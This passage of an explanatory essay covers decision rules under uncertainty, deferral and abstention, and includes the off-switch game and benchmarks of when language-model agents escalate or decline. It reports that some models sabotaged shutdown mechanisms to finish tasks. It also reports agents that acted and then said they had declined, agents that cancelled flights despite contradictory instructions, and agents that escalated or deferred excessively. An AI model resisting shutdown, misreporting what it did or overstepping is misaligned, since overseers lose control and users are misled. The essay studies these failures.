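| Range for p | E-admissible | Maximin | Minimax regret | Share treated if the clinic can split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 to 0.19 | wait | wait | wait | 0% |
| 0.13 to 0.23 | either | treat | wait | 30% |
| 0.17 to 0.205 | either | wait | wait | 14% |
| 0.17 to 0.22 | either | treat | wait | 40% |
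| 0.17 to 0.27 | either | treat | treat | 70% |
| 0.21 to 0.31 | treat | treat | treat | 100% |

When the lowest plausible chance of illness is 0.17, maximin switches from waiting to treating as the highest passes 0.2075, and minimax regret switches as it passes 0.23. Few physicians could say whether the highest was 0.22 or 0.24.

If the range extends 0.05 either side of the estimate, maximin recommends treating whenever the estimate is above 0.17. The physician who alternates between 0.22 and 0.18 then gets consistent advice, but one who alternates between 0.18 and 0.16 does not. Under minimax regret without splitting, the threshold stays at 0.20 and applies to the midpoint of the range, so a physician who says "0.17 to 0.27" gets the same advice as one who says "0.22".

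Splitting removes the jump. If both ends of a ten-point range rise by one point, the share treated rises by ten percentage points until it reaches 100 percent. With a two-point range, the same shift changes the share by 50 percentage points, so even this rule is sensitive to small shifts when the range is narrow and close to the switch point.

The width of the range alone can also change the decision. With an estimate of 0.19, maximin recommends waiting if the possible error is one point and treating if it is three. Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, study what happens when recent experience determines how much a decision maker distrusts its model. In one of their examples, a central bank can fix its exchange rate or let it float within limits. Floating works better if the bank's economic model is reliable. After a bad forecast, the bank trusts its model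 less and fixes the rate. Calm follows, the forecasts look good again, and the bank returns to floating until the next bad forecast. These cycles damage the bank's credibility.

Fudenberg and Mudekereza show that the cycles disappear if the decision-maker gives enough extra weight to simple worst-case scenarios, in which a few outcomes account for most of the probability. The extra weight favours the safe option, whose payoff is the same whatever the outcome. It can also raise long-run payoffs, but it adds another number that someone has to choose.

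### Two bets that together cannot lose

Elga's objection to sets of probabilities concerns a person who gets two offers in quick succession. H is a statement, such as "it will rain tomorrow".

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

The person offered the bets knows that both are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H between the two offers. Elga assumes that a perfectly rational person in this position would accept at least one of the bets, because refusing both gives up the $5 that accepting both guarantees.

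If the person's probability for H is the range from 10 to 80 percent, Bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. E-admissibility and maximality allow the person to refuse each bet on its own, so they seem to allow refusing both.

Elga considers several ways to block this. One is to bet as though the probability were the midpoint, 45 percent. But then a ticket that pays $100 if H is true would be worth exactly $45, which is odd for someone who believes the evidence supports no exact figure. The same objection applies to minimax regret in the treat-or-wait example, where that rule amounts to using the midpoint unless the clinic can split its patients.

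Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to between 60 and 80 percent, making Bet B attractive. By the same logic, people who put on a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain without any new evidence.

Finally, a rule could require anyone who refuses Bet A to accept Bet B. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has a wide range of probabilities for H. Accepting Bet B has the same consequences for her whether she refused Bet A or was never offered it. Elga concludes that rationality can't require her to accept Bet B in the first case but not in the second.

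Some defenders of sets of probabilities reject the premise that a rational person must use the same probability for two separate decisions. Elga attributes this position to Levi. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not established as much as he claims.

Elga (2012) accepts a more concrete reply, based on maximin, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. A person who follows maximin and looks ahead sees that accepting Bet A will lead them to accept Bet B too, which guarantees a gain of $5, whereas refusing Bet A will lead them to refuse Bet B and gain nothing. So they accept both.

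However, Elga notes that maximin can require people to pay to avoid relevant information. For example, suppose a bet wins $3 if a fair coin matches tomorrow's weather (heads and rain, or tails and no rain) and otherwise loses $2. The chance of a match is one half whatever the chance of rain, so the bet is worth 50 cents. If the person sees the coin before deciding, the chance of winning becomes the chance of rain or the chance of no rain. If the chance of rain could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the worst expected value is then −$1.50, and maximin rejects the bet. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 50 cents not to see the coin. A person who minimises expected loss with a single, correctly updated probability would never have a reason to pay to avoid free information.

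Elga's objection applies to perfectly rational agents, and he allows that rules such as maximin may still suit people who fall short of that. A physician whose range reflects errors in her own reports is one of them. But software that makes linked decisions one at a time, and falls back on a default whenever the range allows more than one action, would refuse both bets and forgo the $5. A developer can prevent this by having the program compare whole plans, such as "accept both" and "refuse both", before it takes the first step.

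### When the values are a range

Values can be as hard to pin down as probabilities. Suppose a patient with throat cancer can choose surgery, which offers a longer life but takes away the voice, or radiation, which preserves the voice but offers a shorter life. After long thought, the patient prefers neither. If the two options were equally good, any improvement to one, such as a day less in hospital after surgery, should make the patient prefer it. If the patient still has no preference, the options were not equally good.

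Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have discussed this *small-improvement argument*. One common conclusion is that some options are *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. An opponent can reply that one option is better and the patient doesn't know which. But a patient who is evenly unsure and maximises expected value should still choose whichever option has improved.

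A near tie and an incomparable pair therefore lead to different predictions. In the treat-or-wait example at p = 0.22, the actions tie if a missed illness is about 3.55 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the drug then improves by 0.05 for every patient, treating becomes the better choice. Now suppose the patient's values are consistent with any ratio from 2.5 to 6. Treating could be worse than waiting by 0.23 or better by 0.54. After the same improvement, it could still be worse by 0.18 or better by 0.59, so the improvement doesn't settle the choice. Treating would be better at every ratio in this range only if the drug improved by more than 0.23.

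Offering small improvements could test this, but noise makes the test difficult. If the patient's reported margin has a typical error of 0.50, an improvement of 0.05 at a true tie raises the share of answers that favour treatment from 50 to only 54 percent. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 2,500 answers to each version of the question. A researcher could collect that many from a language model but not from a patient.

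Incomparability can also lead to a bad sequence of choices. A patient who may choose either option could switch from improved surgery to radiation, then from radiation to ordinary surgery, and end up plainly worse off. Bewley's rule, applied to values, prevents this because neither switch is an improvement under every ratio.

### Robust decision making

Committees that plan for the next century may be unsure of dozens of inputs at once, including how to value the results. *Robust decision making* is a method for such problems that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed around 2000. It looks for a strategy that does reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, used an early version to study whether governments should subsidise low-emission energy technology as well as tax carbon.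 The analysis had these steps:

1. **Build a model.** Simulated energy users choose among technologies with high, medium and low emissions. They differ in what they want and in how much risk they accept, and they learn about new technologies from other users. Technologies can become cheaper as more users adopt them.
2. **Set plausible ranges.** The model has more than 40 parameters, many of them highly uncertain. For example, the researchers let the sensitivity of economic growth to energy costs vary from 0 to 0.1.
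3. **Discard implausible combinations.** The model had to reproduce the energy market and emissions of 1995. A new technology also had to take at least 20 years to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market. A search program found 1,611 combinations of parameters, with future emissions ranging from about 1 to more than 30 billion tons of carbon a year.
4. **Define strategies that adapt.** The carbon tax starts at $100 a ton, rises by 5 percent a year and returns to $100 if the economy shrinks. The subsidy starts at 40 percent of the technology's cost. It ends when low-emission technology reaches half the market, or after 15 years if its share is still below 20 percent. The researchers compared the tax alone, the subsidy alone and both together.
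5. **Compare regrets.** To keep the comparison manageable, they varied the five parameters that mattered most and fixed the others at their averages. They then calculated each strategy's regret in each future.
6. **Look for counterexamples.** They searched the full set of combinations for futures that contradicted their conclusions. If such futures turn up, analysts can design new strategies and repeat the process.

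The tax and subsidy together did better than the tax alone if users had varied preferences and either learned a lot from one another or gained a lot from falling costs. Otherwise, the tax alone was the most efficient. The subsidy alone was never a viable response to climate change.

These results show a government which facts its choice depends on, which is more useful than a single forecast that few people would believe. The choice still has a switch point, though. Robalino and Lempert estimate that policy makers should prefer the combined strategy if they put the probability that learning and falling costs are important at about one third or more. A minister who says 30 percent and one who says 40 percent may still reach opposite conclusions. The study reduces more than 40 uncertain inputs to a few questions that the ministers can argue about directly.

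### Does robustness smuggle in probabilities?

Supporters of robust decision making often say that nobody can assign trustworthy probabilities to the distant future. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that the method needs such probabilities anyway. A strategy is called robust if it does well in most plausible futures, or under most plausible probabilities, and "most" requires a way to measure how large each part of the set is.

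The idea has been traced to Martin Starr's *domain criterion* of 1966, which selects the action that is best over the largest share of the possible probabilities. In the treat-or-wait example, treating is best from 0.20 to 0.27, or 70 percent of the range, so the criterion selects treatment. But this calculation gives equal weight to equal intervals of p. If those weights express how likely each value of p is to be the right one, the physician can use them to calculate an average of 0.22 and minimise expected loss with that single probability, which the range was supposed to replace.

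The choice of weights can also decide the answer. If the physician weights probabilities evenly from 0.16 to 0.24, treating and waiting are each best over half the range. If the physician weights the odds evenly instead, treating is best over 52 percent of the range. Weighting the logarithm of the odds evenly lowers that share to 46 percent, which favors waiting.

Mogensen and Thorstad suggest replying that averaging makes sense only if exactly one probability in the set is correct. If the evidence supports no single probability, as many defenders of sets believe, the weights measure how much of the set favours an action, not how likely anything is to be true. They are unsure how many people this will persuade. Supporters of the method often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when the set contains possible futures instead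 of probabilities, because exactly one future will happen.

For elicited inputs, the worry seems justified in the more common case, where the physician's range reflects error around a correct figure. The probabilities in the range are then candidates for that figure, and any weights on them act as probabilities, so it is better to state the weights openly and check them against past errors. A count of Robalino and Lempert's 1,611 combinations would be especially hard to interpret, because the number in each region depends partly on how the search program worked.

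### Why settle for good enough?

The domain criterion selects the action that is best under the most probabilities, while robust decision making usually selects one that is good enough under the most probabilities, which its supporters call satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should settle for good enough when all the options are already known, since doing so no longer saves the effort of searching for them.

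They find a better answer in voting theory by treating each probability in the set as a voter. Under the domain criterion, each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a tax with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If the ballot lists two versions of the subsidy and the 60 percent divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins with 40 percent. Under *approval voting*, voters choose every option they find acceptable, so supporters of one subsidy can also vote for the other.

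The same thing can happen in the clinic. With a range from 0.17 to 0.27, treating is best over 70 percent of the range and waiting over 30 percent. If the clinic stocks three almost identical drugs, each slightly better than the others over a third of the range above 0.20, each drug is best over about 23 percent of the full range, so waiting has the largest share and is chosen. If the physician instead accepts any action with an expected loss of at most 0.85, all three drugs are acceptable over the whole range and waiting over about 43 percent of it.

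This defence works only if "good enough" is a fixed standard. Analysts often define it by regret, for example as being within 0.10 of the best action. At p = 0.22, both treating and waiting meet that standard. If a new drug with an expected loss of 0.60 becomes available, neither does, although neither has become worse. Robert Lempert and his colleagues defend regret, arguing that decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish in hindsight. Mogensen and Thorstad give more weight to avoiding spoilers like the new drug, and they add that an uninhabitable planet would be a catastrophe even if no available policy could have prevented it.

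A fixed standard has its own switch point, as in info-gap theory. For the original two actions, treating is acceptable over more of the range than waiting if the highest acceptable loss is above about 0.747, and waiting is acceptable over more of it if the limit is between 0.68 and 0.747. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may not be the best voting method here, since other methods partly avoid split votes without needing a standard of "good enough". They consider this the most serious obstacle to justifying the method.

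## When should an agent hand over the decision or decline to act?

Under minimax regret, maximin and the other rules for a range of inputs, the physician or program that produced the range still makes the choice. Often a specialist, a manager or a more capable model could decide instead. *Deferral* means handing them the decision, which takes time or money. *Abstention* is broader and covers any case in which an agent declines to answer or act, whether or not anyone else then decides.

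### Chow's rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a program that classifies patterns should reject a case instead of guessing. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and a rejection carries a loss of *c*, the program should reject whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than *c*. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this as two cutoffs. The program answers "yes" if the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answers "no" if it is below *c*, and rejects the case if it is in between. With *c* = 0.2, the program answers only when one option has a probability above 80 percent. It gives the same answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so it doesn't need a more precise estimate.

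The two kinds of mistake in the treat-or-wait example have different costs, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose the physician can refer the patient to a specialist at a cost of 0.6, and the specialist always makes the right choice. Referral is better than waiting when 4p is above 0.6, so when p is above 0.15. It is better than treating when 1 − p is above 0.6, so when p is below 0.40. In general, if deferring costs *d*, an unnecessary treatment costs *a* and a missed illness costs *b*, the physician should defer when

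d/b < p < 1 − d/a.

| Cost of deferring | Range of p in which deferring is best |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.175 to 0.30 |
| 0.80 | none |

The range vanishes at 0.80 because the better of treating and waiting never has an expected loss above 0.80.

Deferral replaces one switch point with two, just as asking a question does. If referring the decision carries a loss of 0.6, reports of 0.18 and 0.22 both lead to a referral, but reports of 0.14 and 0.16 lead to different actions. These new reversals do less harm than the old one. At the original switch point, a wrong choice adds 0.05 to the expected loss for each percentage point between p and the switch point. At the new switch points, it adds 0.04 per percentage point near p = 0.15 and 0.01 near p = 0.40.

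Chow's rule assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, if a program's reported p is always 0.05 too high, the right cutoffs for the reported value are 0.20 and 0.45. A developer can make that correction only after comparing the reported values with patients' outcomes.

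### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Now suppose the specialist misses 10 percent of sick patients and treats 10 percent of healthy ones. Deferring has an expected loss of

0.6 + 0.1 × 4p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.3p,

so it is best only when p is between 0.19 and 0.23. If the specialist's error rate is above 12.5 percent, deferring is never best. The physician who alternates between 0.22 and 0.18 is back to inconsistent decisions, since she refers the patient one week and waits the next.

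Medical researchers use the same calculation for imperfect tests. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for the two thresholds when a test detects a share Se of sick patients, correctly clears a share Sp of healthy ones, and has a cost d:

lower threshold = [(1 − Sp)a + d] / [(1 − Sp)a + Se × b]

upper threshold = [Sp × a − d] / [Sp × a + (1 − Se)b]

With Se and Sp both at 0.9, they give 0.19 and 0.23 again.

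An expert's error rate usually varies from case to case and is unknown in advance. Learning-to-defer methods estimate it from past cases that include the expert's decision. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that if all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert carries no penalty, the best system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Learning to defer reduces to rejection with a fixed penalty when deferring carries the same penalty for every patient.

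Their method adds "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. Training raises the score of the correct answer in every case, and also raises the score of "defer" in cases the expert got right. Suppose a patient has a 0.78 chance of being healthy, and the expert has a 0.90 chance of classifying the patient correctly. The ideal scores are 0.78/1.90 = 0.41 for "healthy", 0.12 for "ill" and 0.90/1.90 = 0.47 for "defer", so the model defers.

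Building the model first and adding a deferral rule later can be a mistake. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the model can only divide the data with straight lines. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and ends up fitting neither. If it is trained together with its deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn to classify the smaller one well.

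Whether to defer therefore depends on both the model's uncertainty and the expert's advantage. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert. A blurred X-ray may be as hard for the radiologist as for the software, in which case deferring would help little. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), the penalty for deferring wrongly is proportional to the difference between the two deciders' chances of error, so a wrong deferral matters little when those chances are similar.

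### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about the estimate

The best action can be clear even when the diagnosis is very uncertain. A program might recommend treatment whenever p, the probability that the patient is ill, is above 0.20. At p = 0.50 the patient is as likely to be ill as healthy, but p would have to fall by 30 points before waiting became better than treating. At p = 0.21 the patient is probably healthy, but a fall of just over one point reverses the recommendation.

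These two situations are easy to confuse because they coincide when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The switch point is then 0.50, so the patient with the most uncertain diagnosis also has the shortest reversal distance. When one mistake is four times as bad as the other, the switch point moves away from 0.50 and the two situations no longer coincide. They also call for different reviewers. Someone who can find out whether the patient is ill, perhaps with a test, removes doubt about the outcome. A colleague who only reads the same chart more carefully can at best supply the right value of p.

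| Reported p | Typical error in p | Reversal distance | Value of learning the right p | Value of learning whether the patient is ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.78 |
| 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.153 | 0.78 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.004 | 0.60 |

A careful colleague who charges 0.05 is worth consulting only in the second row, where the recommendation is close to the switch point and the estimate is poor. A specialist with a perfect test is worth up to 0.60 even in the third row, where the recommendation is stable. A short reversal distance is therefore a reason to defer only if the input is unreliable and the reviewer can improve it.

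The size of the error may be hard to see. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between rejecting *ambiguous* cases and rejecting *novel* ones. In an ambiguous case, sick and healthy patients may look alike on the recorded measurements, so more training data of the same kind doesn't help. A novel case is unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor has broken. The model may still output an ordinary-looking p of 0.40, far from any switch point, even though the training data provide no basis for that number. A separate program that compares each patient with the training data can catch novel cases before they reach the model, but it can't identify ambiguous cases among the familiar ones.

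### More confidence for higher stakes

Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, gives a different reason for deferring, which depends on how sure a person is of their probabilities. He describes two patients who each have a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, while the evidence for the other is contradictory. The standard theory requires the same recommendation for both, but Hill thinks a doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

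Hill represents this with a series of nested ranges. The narrowest contains the doctor's best guess, and the wider the range, the more confident the doctor is that the probability lies inside it. Gärdenfors and Sahlin also kept only the probabilities that were reliable enough. Hill adds that the choice of range should depend on the stakes, so that a more important decision has to hold across a wider range.

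Hill (2015), in *Confidence as a Source of Deferral*, turns this into a rule for deferring:

1. If one action is best under every probability in the range that the stakes require, choose it.
2. If not, compare the cost of deferring with the cost of deciding without enough confidence, and defer if deferring costs less.
3. Otherwise, decide using the best guess.

Suppose the best guess for p is 0.22 and the penalty for deferring is 2. The rows multiply both losses by 10 and then by 100, which leaves the switch point at 0.20.

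| Loss from unnecessary treatment and from missed illness | Range required | Cost of deciding without enough confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 0.21 to 0.23 | does not apply | treat |
| 10 and 40 | 0.18 to 0.26 | 1 | treat, on the best guess |
| 100 and 400 | 0.12 to 0.32 | 10 | defer |

The physician is confident enough as long as the required range stays above 0.20, so in this theory the reversal distance determines how high the stakes can be before she has to consider deferring. The theory still has switch points at the stakes where the range first reaches 0.20 and where the cost of deciding first exceeds 2.

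In another paper, Hill applies the same idea to values, arguing that someone should defer when they aren't confident enough in the relevant preferences, given the decision's importance. A patient might be sure enough how much side effects matter to them to choose a painkiller, but not sure enough of their preferences to choose between keeping their voice and living longer. If they can't defer, one strategy Hill (2016) suggests in *Incomplete preferences and confidence* is to choose using only the beliefs they hold with enough confidence.

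Most economic theories explain deferral by what the other person knows. Hill points out that investors pay fund managers whose information doesn't seem to justify the fee, and that people consult horoscopes and oracles before big decisions. He explains this behaviour by the discomfort of choosing without enough confidence. That is a less convincing reason for software to defer, because a program feels no discomfort, and paying a reviewer who knows nothing more doesn't help the patient. Hill also sketches a version of his theory where the value of deferring is the value of the other person's information plus the cost of deciding. A developer could use the second term to represent a real benefit of deferring, such as patients' trust in decisions that a named person has to answer for, but would have to specify that benefit and state its size.

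### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the *off-switch game*, in which a robot aims to satisfy a person's preferences but doesn't know them exactly. The robot can act at once, do nothing or defer to the person, who then either lets it go ahead or switches it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) summarises and extends this work.

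Suppose an assistant is 80 percent sure that its user wants a message sent. Sending it is worth 1 if the user wants it and −1 if not, and doing nothing is worth 0.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Send the message | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Defer to a user who never errs | 0.8 |
| Defer to a user who errs 10% of the time | 0.7 |
| Defer to a user who errs 30% of the time | 0.5 |

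The assistant gains from deferring only if the user's error rate is below 20 percent, which is the assistant's own chance of being wrong. This is the learning-to-defer rule with the off switch in place of the expert. An assistant that is 99 percent confident would defer only to a user who errs less than 1 percent of the time. An overconfident assistant therefore has less reason to accept correction, even if its goals match the user's.

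Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot always stays under human supervision if the person is fully rational. If the person's judgment is limited, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A robot that makes a single best guess about those preferences, as ordinary neural networks do, does not meet this condition.

Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and making them pick one. Someone with incomplete preferences may find the answers incomparable but has to pick anyway, and may pick differently the next time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such a person will look irrational to the robot, which gives the robot less reason to defer. They conclude that the robot must allow for incomplete preferences.

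Someone who can't detect small differences will also reverse their choices, but only between nearly tied options. It would be a mistake to overrule them on large matters because they were inconsistent on small ones. A robot can avoid this by estimating the person's error rate for each size of difference, instead of using one overall rate.

A robot that defers also has to obey when the person says stop. According to Benavoli and colleagues, earlier experiments found that models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no task is valuable enough to justify ignoring it. If ignoring it instead carried a finite penalty of 100, a task worth 101 would justify doing so. However, a robot that followed the absolute rule strictly would sacrifice any amount of useful work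 to reduce even a tiny chance of evading a shutdown, so the developer has to define evasion narrowly.

### When language models escalate

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured how sure language models need to be before they act without a person. If a wrong action is *R* times as bad as asking a person, a model should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − 1/*R*. With *R* = 4, that threshold is 75 percent.

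Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or which of two films a viewer rated higher. The prompt usually included a statistic that showed how accurate a prediction was likely to be, for instance that 91 percent of applicants with similar credit scores got their loans. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person. The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. The last column of the table gives the cost ratio that would justify that threshold.

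| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio R that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

When a prediction is 80 percent likely to be right, GPT-5-mini usually acts on it and GPT-5-nano usually escalates, although the same company makes both. A threshold above 100 percent means the fitted line predicts mostly escalation even when the prediction is certain to be right. Model size did not predict the threshold. The straight line is a rough summary, since several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The prompts behind these thresholds gave no costs, so no threshold in the table was wrong for the task. Yamin and colleagues likewise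 found that some models almost always deferred when prompts gave no costs.

The researchers then told two models that a wrong action is four times as bad as escalating. The table shows how often each model made the better choice at that ratio.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

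Qwen improved only when it had both the costs and time to reason about them, while either one helped GPT-5-mini. Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that showed how to read the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by R and compare the result with 1. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on film ratings, which the training examples did not cover.

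This is a modest achievement, because a two-line program could do the same comparison. The hard part is knowing the accuracy. When the researchers removed the statistic from the prompt, the trained model made up a figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent, and at R = 4 it chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

### Do models act on their own chances of success?

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 if it succeeded or lose $1 if it failed. Before deciding, it stated its chance of success. The researchers picked the contracts so that each model could complete about half, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average.

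The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated chances of success, but those chances were too high. Even after repeated failures in the same conversation, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts and earned more as a result, mainly because it became more cautious, not because it got better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and continued to earn about zero.

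"Roughly fitted" is a fairly weak standard, because the researchers estimated each model's attitude to risk from the same choices. Even so, the result suggests that once the payoffs are explicit, poor estimates cause more bad decisions than poor use of the estimates. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's results are consistent with this. They inferred how accurate each model believed it was from how often it escalated without the statistic, and found overconfidence in 66 percent of the combinations of model and condition.

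Long tasks make these estimates harder. When Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after each step of a programming task, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as the task went on. Lin, Lan and colleagues (*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

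Good estimates for each step don't necessarily combine into a good estimate for the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of being right, the task has a 60 percent chance when errors are independent, but a 95 percent chance when they always occur together. Lin and colleagues add that an agent deciding whether to hand over needs to know whether intervening now would change the outcome. Escalating a task does little good if it will probably fail whoever does it.

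### Handing over partway through

An agent can also start a task and hand it over when things go badly. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for a small model that can pass its work to a larger one. If the only alternative is to finish alone, the small model should escalate when its chance of success falls below

q − γ/L + nκ/L,

where *q* is the larger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of escalating, *L* is the cost of a wrong answer, *n* is the number of steps left and *κ* is the cost of each step. Suppose the larger model is right 95 percent of the time, escalating costs 1, a wrong answer costs 10 and each step costs 0.01. With 100 steps left, the threshold is 95 percent. At the last step it is 85 percent, because escalating no longer saves the cost of the remaining steps.

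Under this simple rule, the model hands over too readily, because it could continue for a few steps, learn more about its chances and escalate later. Shaikh proves that the best rule also has a threshold at each step, and that the loss from using an estimated chance of success depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. No choice of threshold can correct for a model that is confidently wrong, because its estimated chance of success never falls low enough to trigger the handover.

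In a test with two small Qwen programming models, escalating partway through an answer gave better results for the same cost than waiting for the complete answer before deciding whether to escalate. The test used one fixed threshold, so it doesn't show whether the more elaborate rule is worth the added complexity.

### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes the agent should decline because the request is contradictory or a tool has failed. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this in *AGENTABSTAIN*, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should go ahead with one version of each task, while the other version changes a single detail so that the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

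None of the 17 models reached 60 percent, and their average was 45.7 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 59.4. On average, models handled 80.6 percent of the tasks they should do and 59.1 percent of those they should decline. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool and worst when they found conflicting evidence.

The models were no more careful in tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, than in tasks that only involved providing information. They declined correctly in 58.5 percent of the action tasks and 61.8 percent of the information tasks. A rule based on expected loss would require more certainty before an irreversible action.

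| What the agent did when it should have declined | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Took no forbidden action and said why or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Took no forbidden action but gave no clear refusal | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead and then said it had declined | 2.6% |

The last row is the rarest but probably the worst, because the user believes nothing has happened. In another case, seven models cancelled a flight before they detected that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem appeared only during the task, it had already appeared in a tool's output to the agent, which carried on.

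Newer models were not consistently better at declining. Later Claude and Gemini models improved, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks and worse at refusing them. Liu and colleagues decided in advance which tasks an agent should decline, without specifying how bad a wrong action or an unnecessary refusal would be. The scores therefore measure whether agents notice a problem, but not whether they weigh it sensibly against the value of finishing the task.

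### The cost of deferring too often

Telling an agent to escalate whenever it has any doubt could overload the reviewers. If every value of p is equally common, deferring when p is between 0.15 and 0.40 sends them a quarter of all patients. If they have time for only 5 percent, the clinic can raise the penalty for deferring in its calculation to 0.76. This narrows the range to between 0.19 and 0.24, where their help is most valuable.

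Reviewers can also get worse during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 82.74 percent in the early morning to 71.70 percent in the late morning. Suppose the specialist in the treat-or-wait example clears healthy patients at those rates and never misses an illness. At a cost of 0.6, deferring is best for p between 0.19 and 0.27 in the early morning, but not for any p by late morning.

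Mou and colleagues propose a deferral rule that uses the expert's recent record. It did better than standard methods on three tasks, although the experts were simulated. The software gets data on the expert's performance only from cases it defers, so it may stop deferring to a tired radiologist and then have no way to detect that she has recovered. Occasionally deferring a case to check her performance would avoid this.

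Delay can also cancel the benefit of deferring. If waiting for the specialist adds a loss of 1 for every sick patient, a quarter of the loss from missing the illness altogether, deferring has an expected loss of 0.6 + p and is never better than both of the other actions. If instead one in five referrals gets no reply and those patients go untreated, the range of p in which deferring is best shrinks to between 0.19 and 0.22, even if the specialist is always right about the others.

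An agent that declines to act without handing the case to anyone has in effect chosen to wait. At p = 0.40, waiting has an expected loss of 1.60, compared with 0.60 for treating. Stopping partway through a task can also be worse than either finishing it or never starting it, as when an agent cancels a traveller's flight and then declines to book another.
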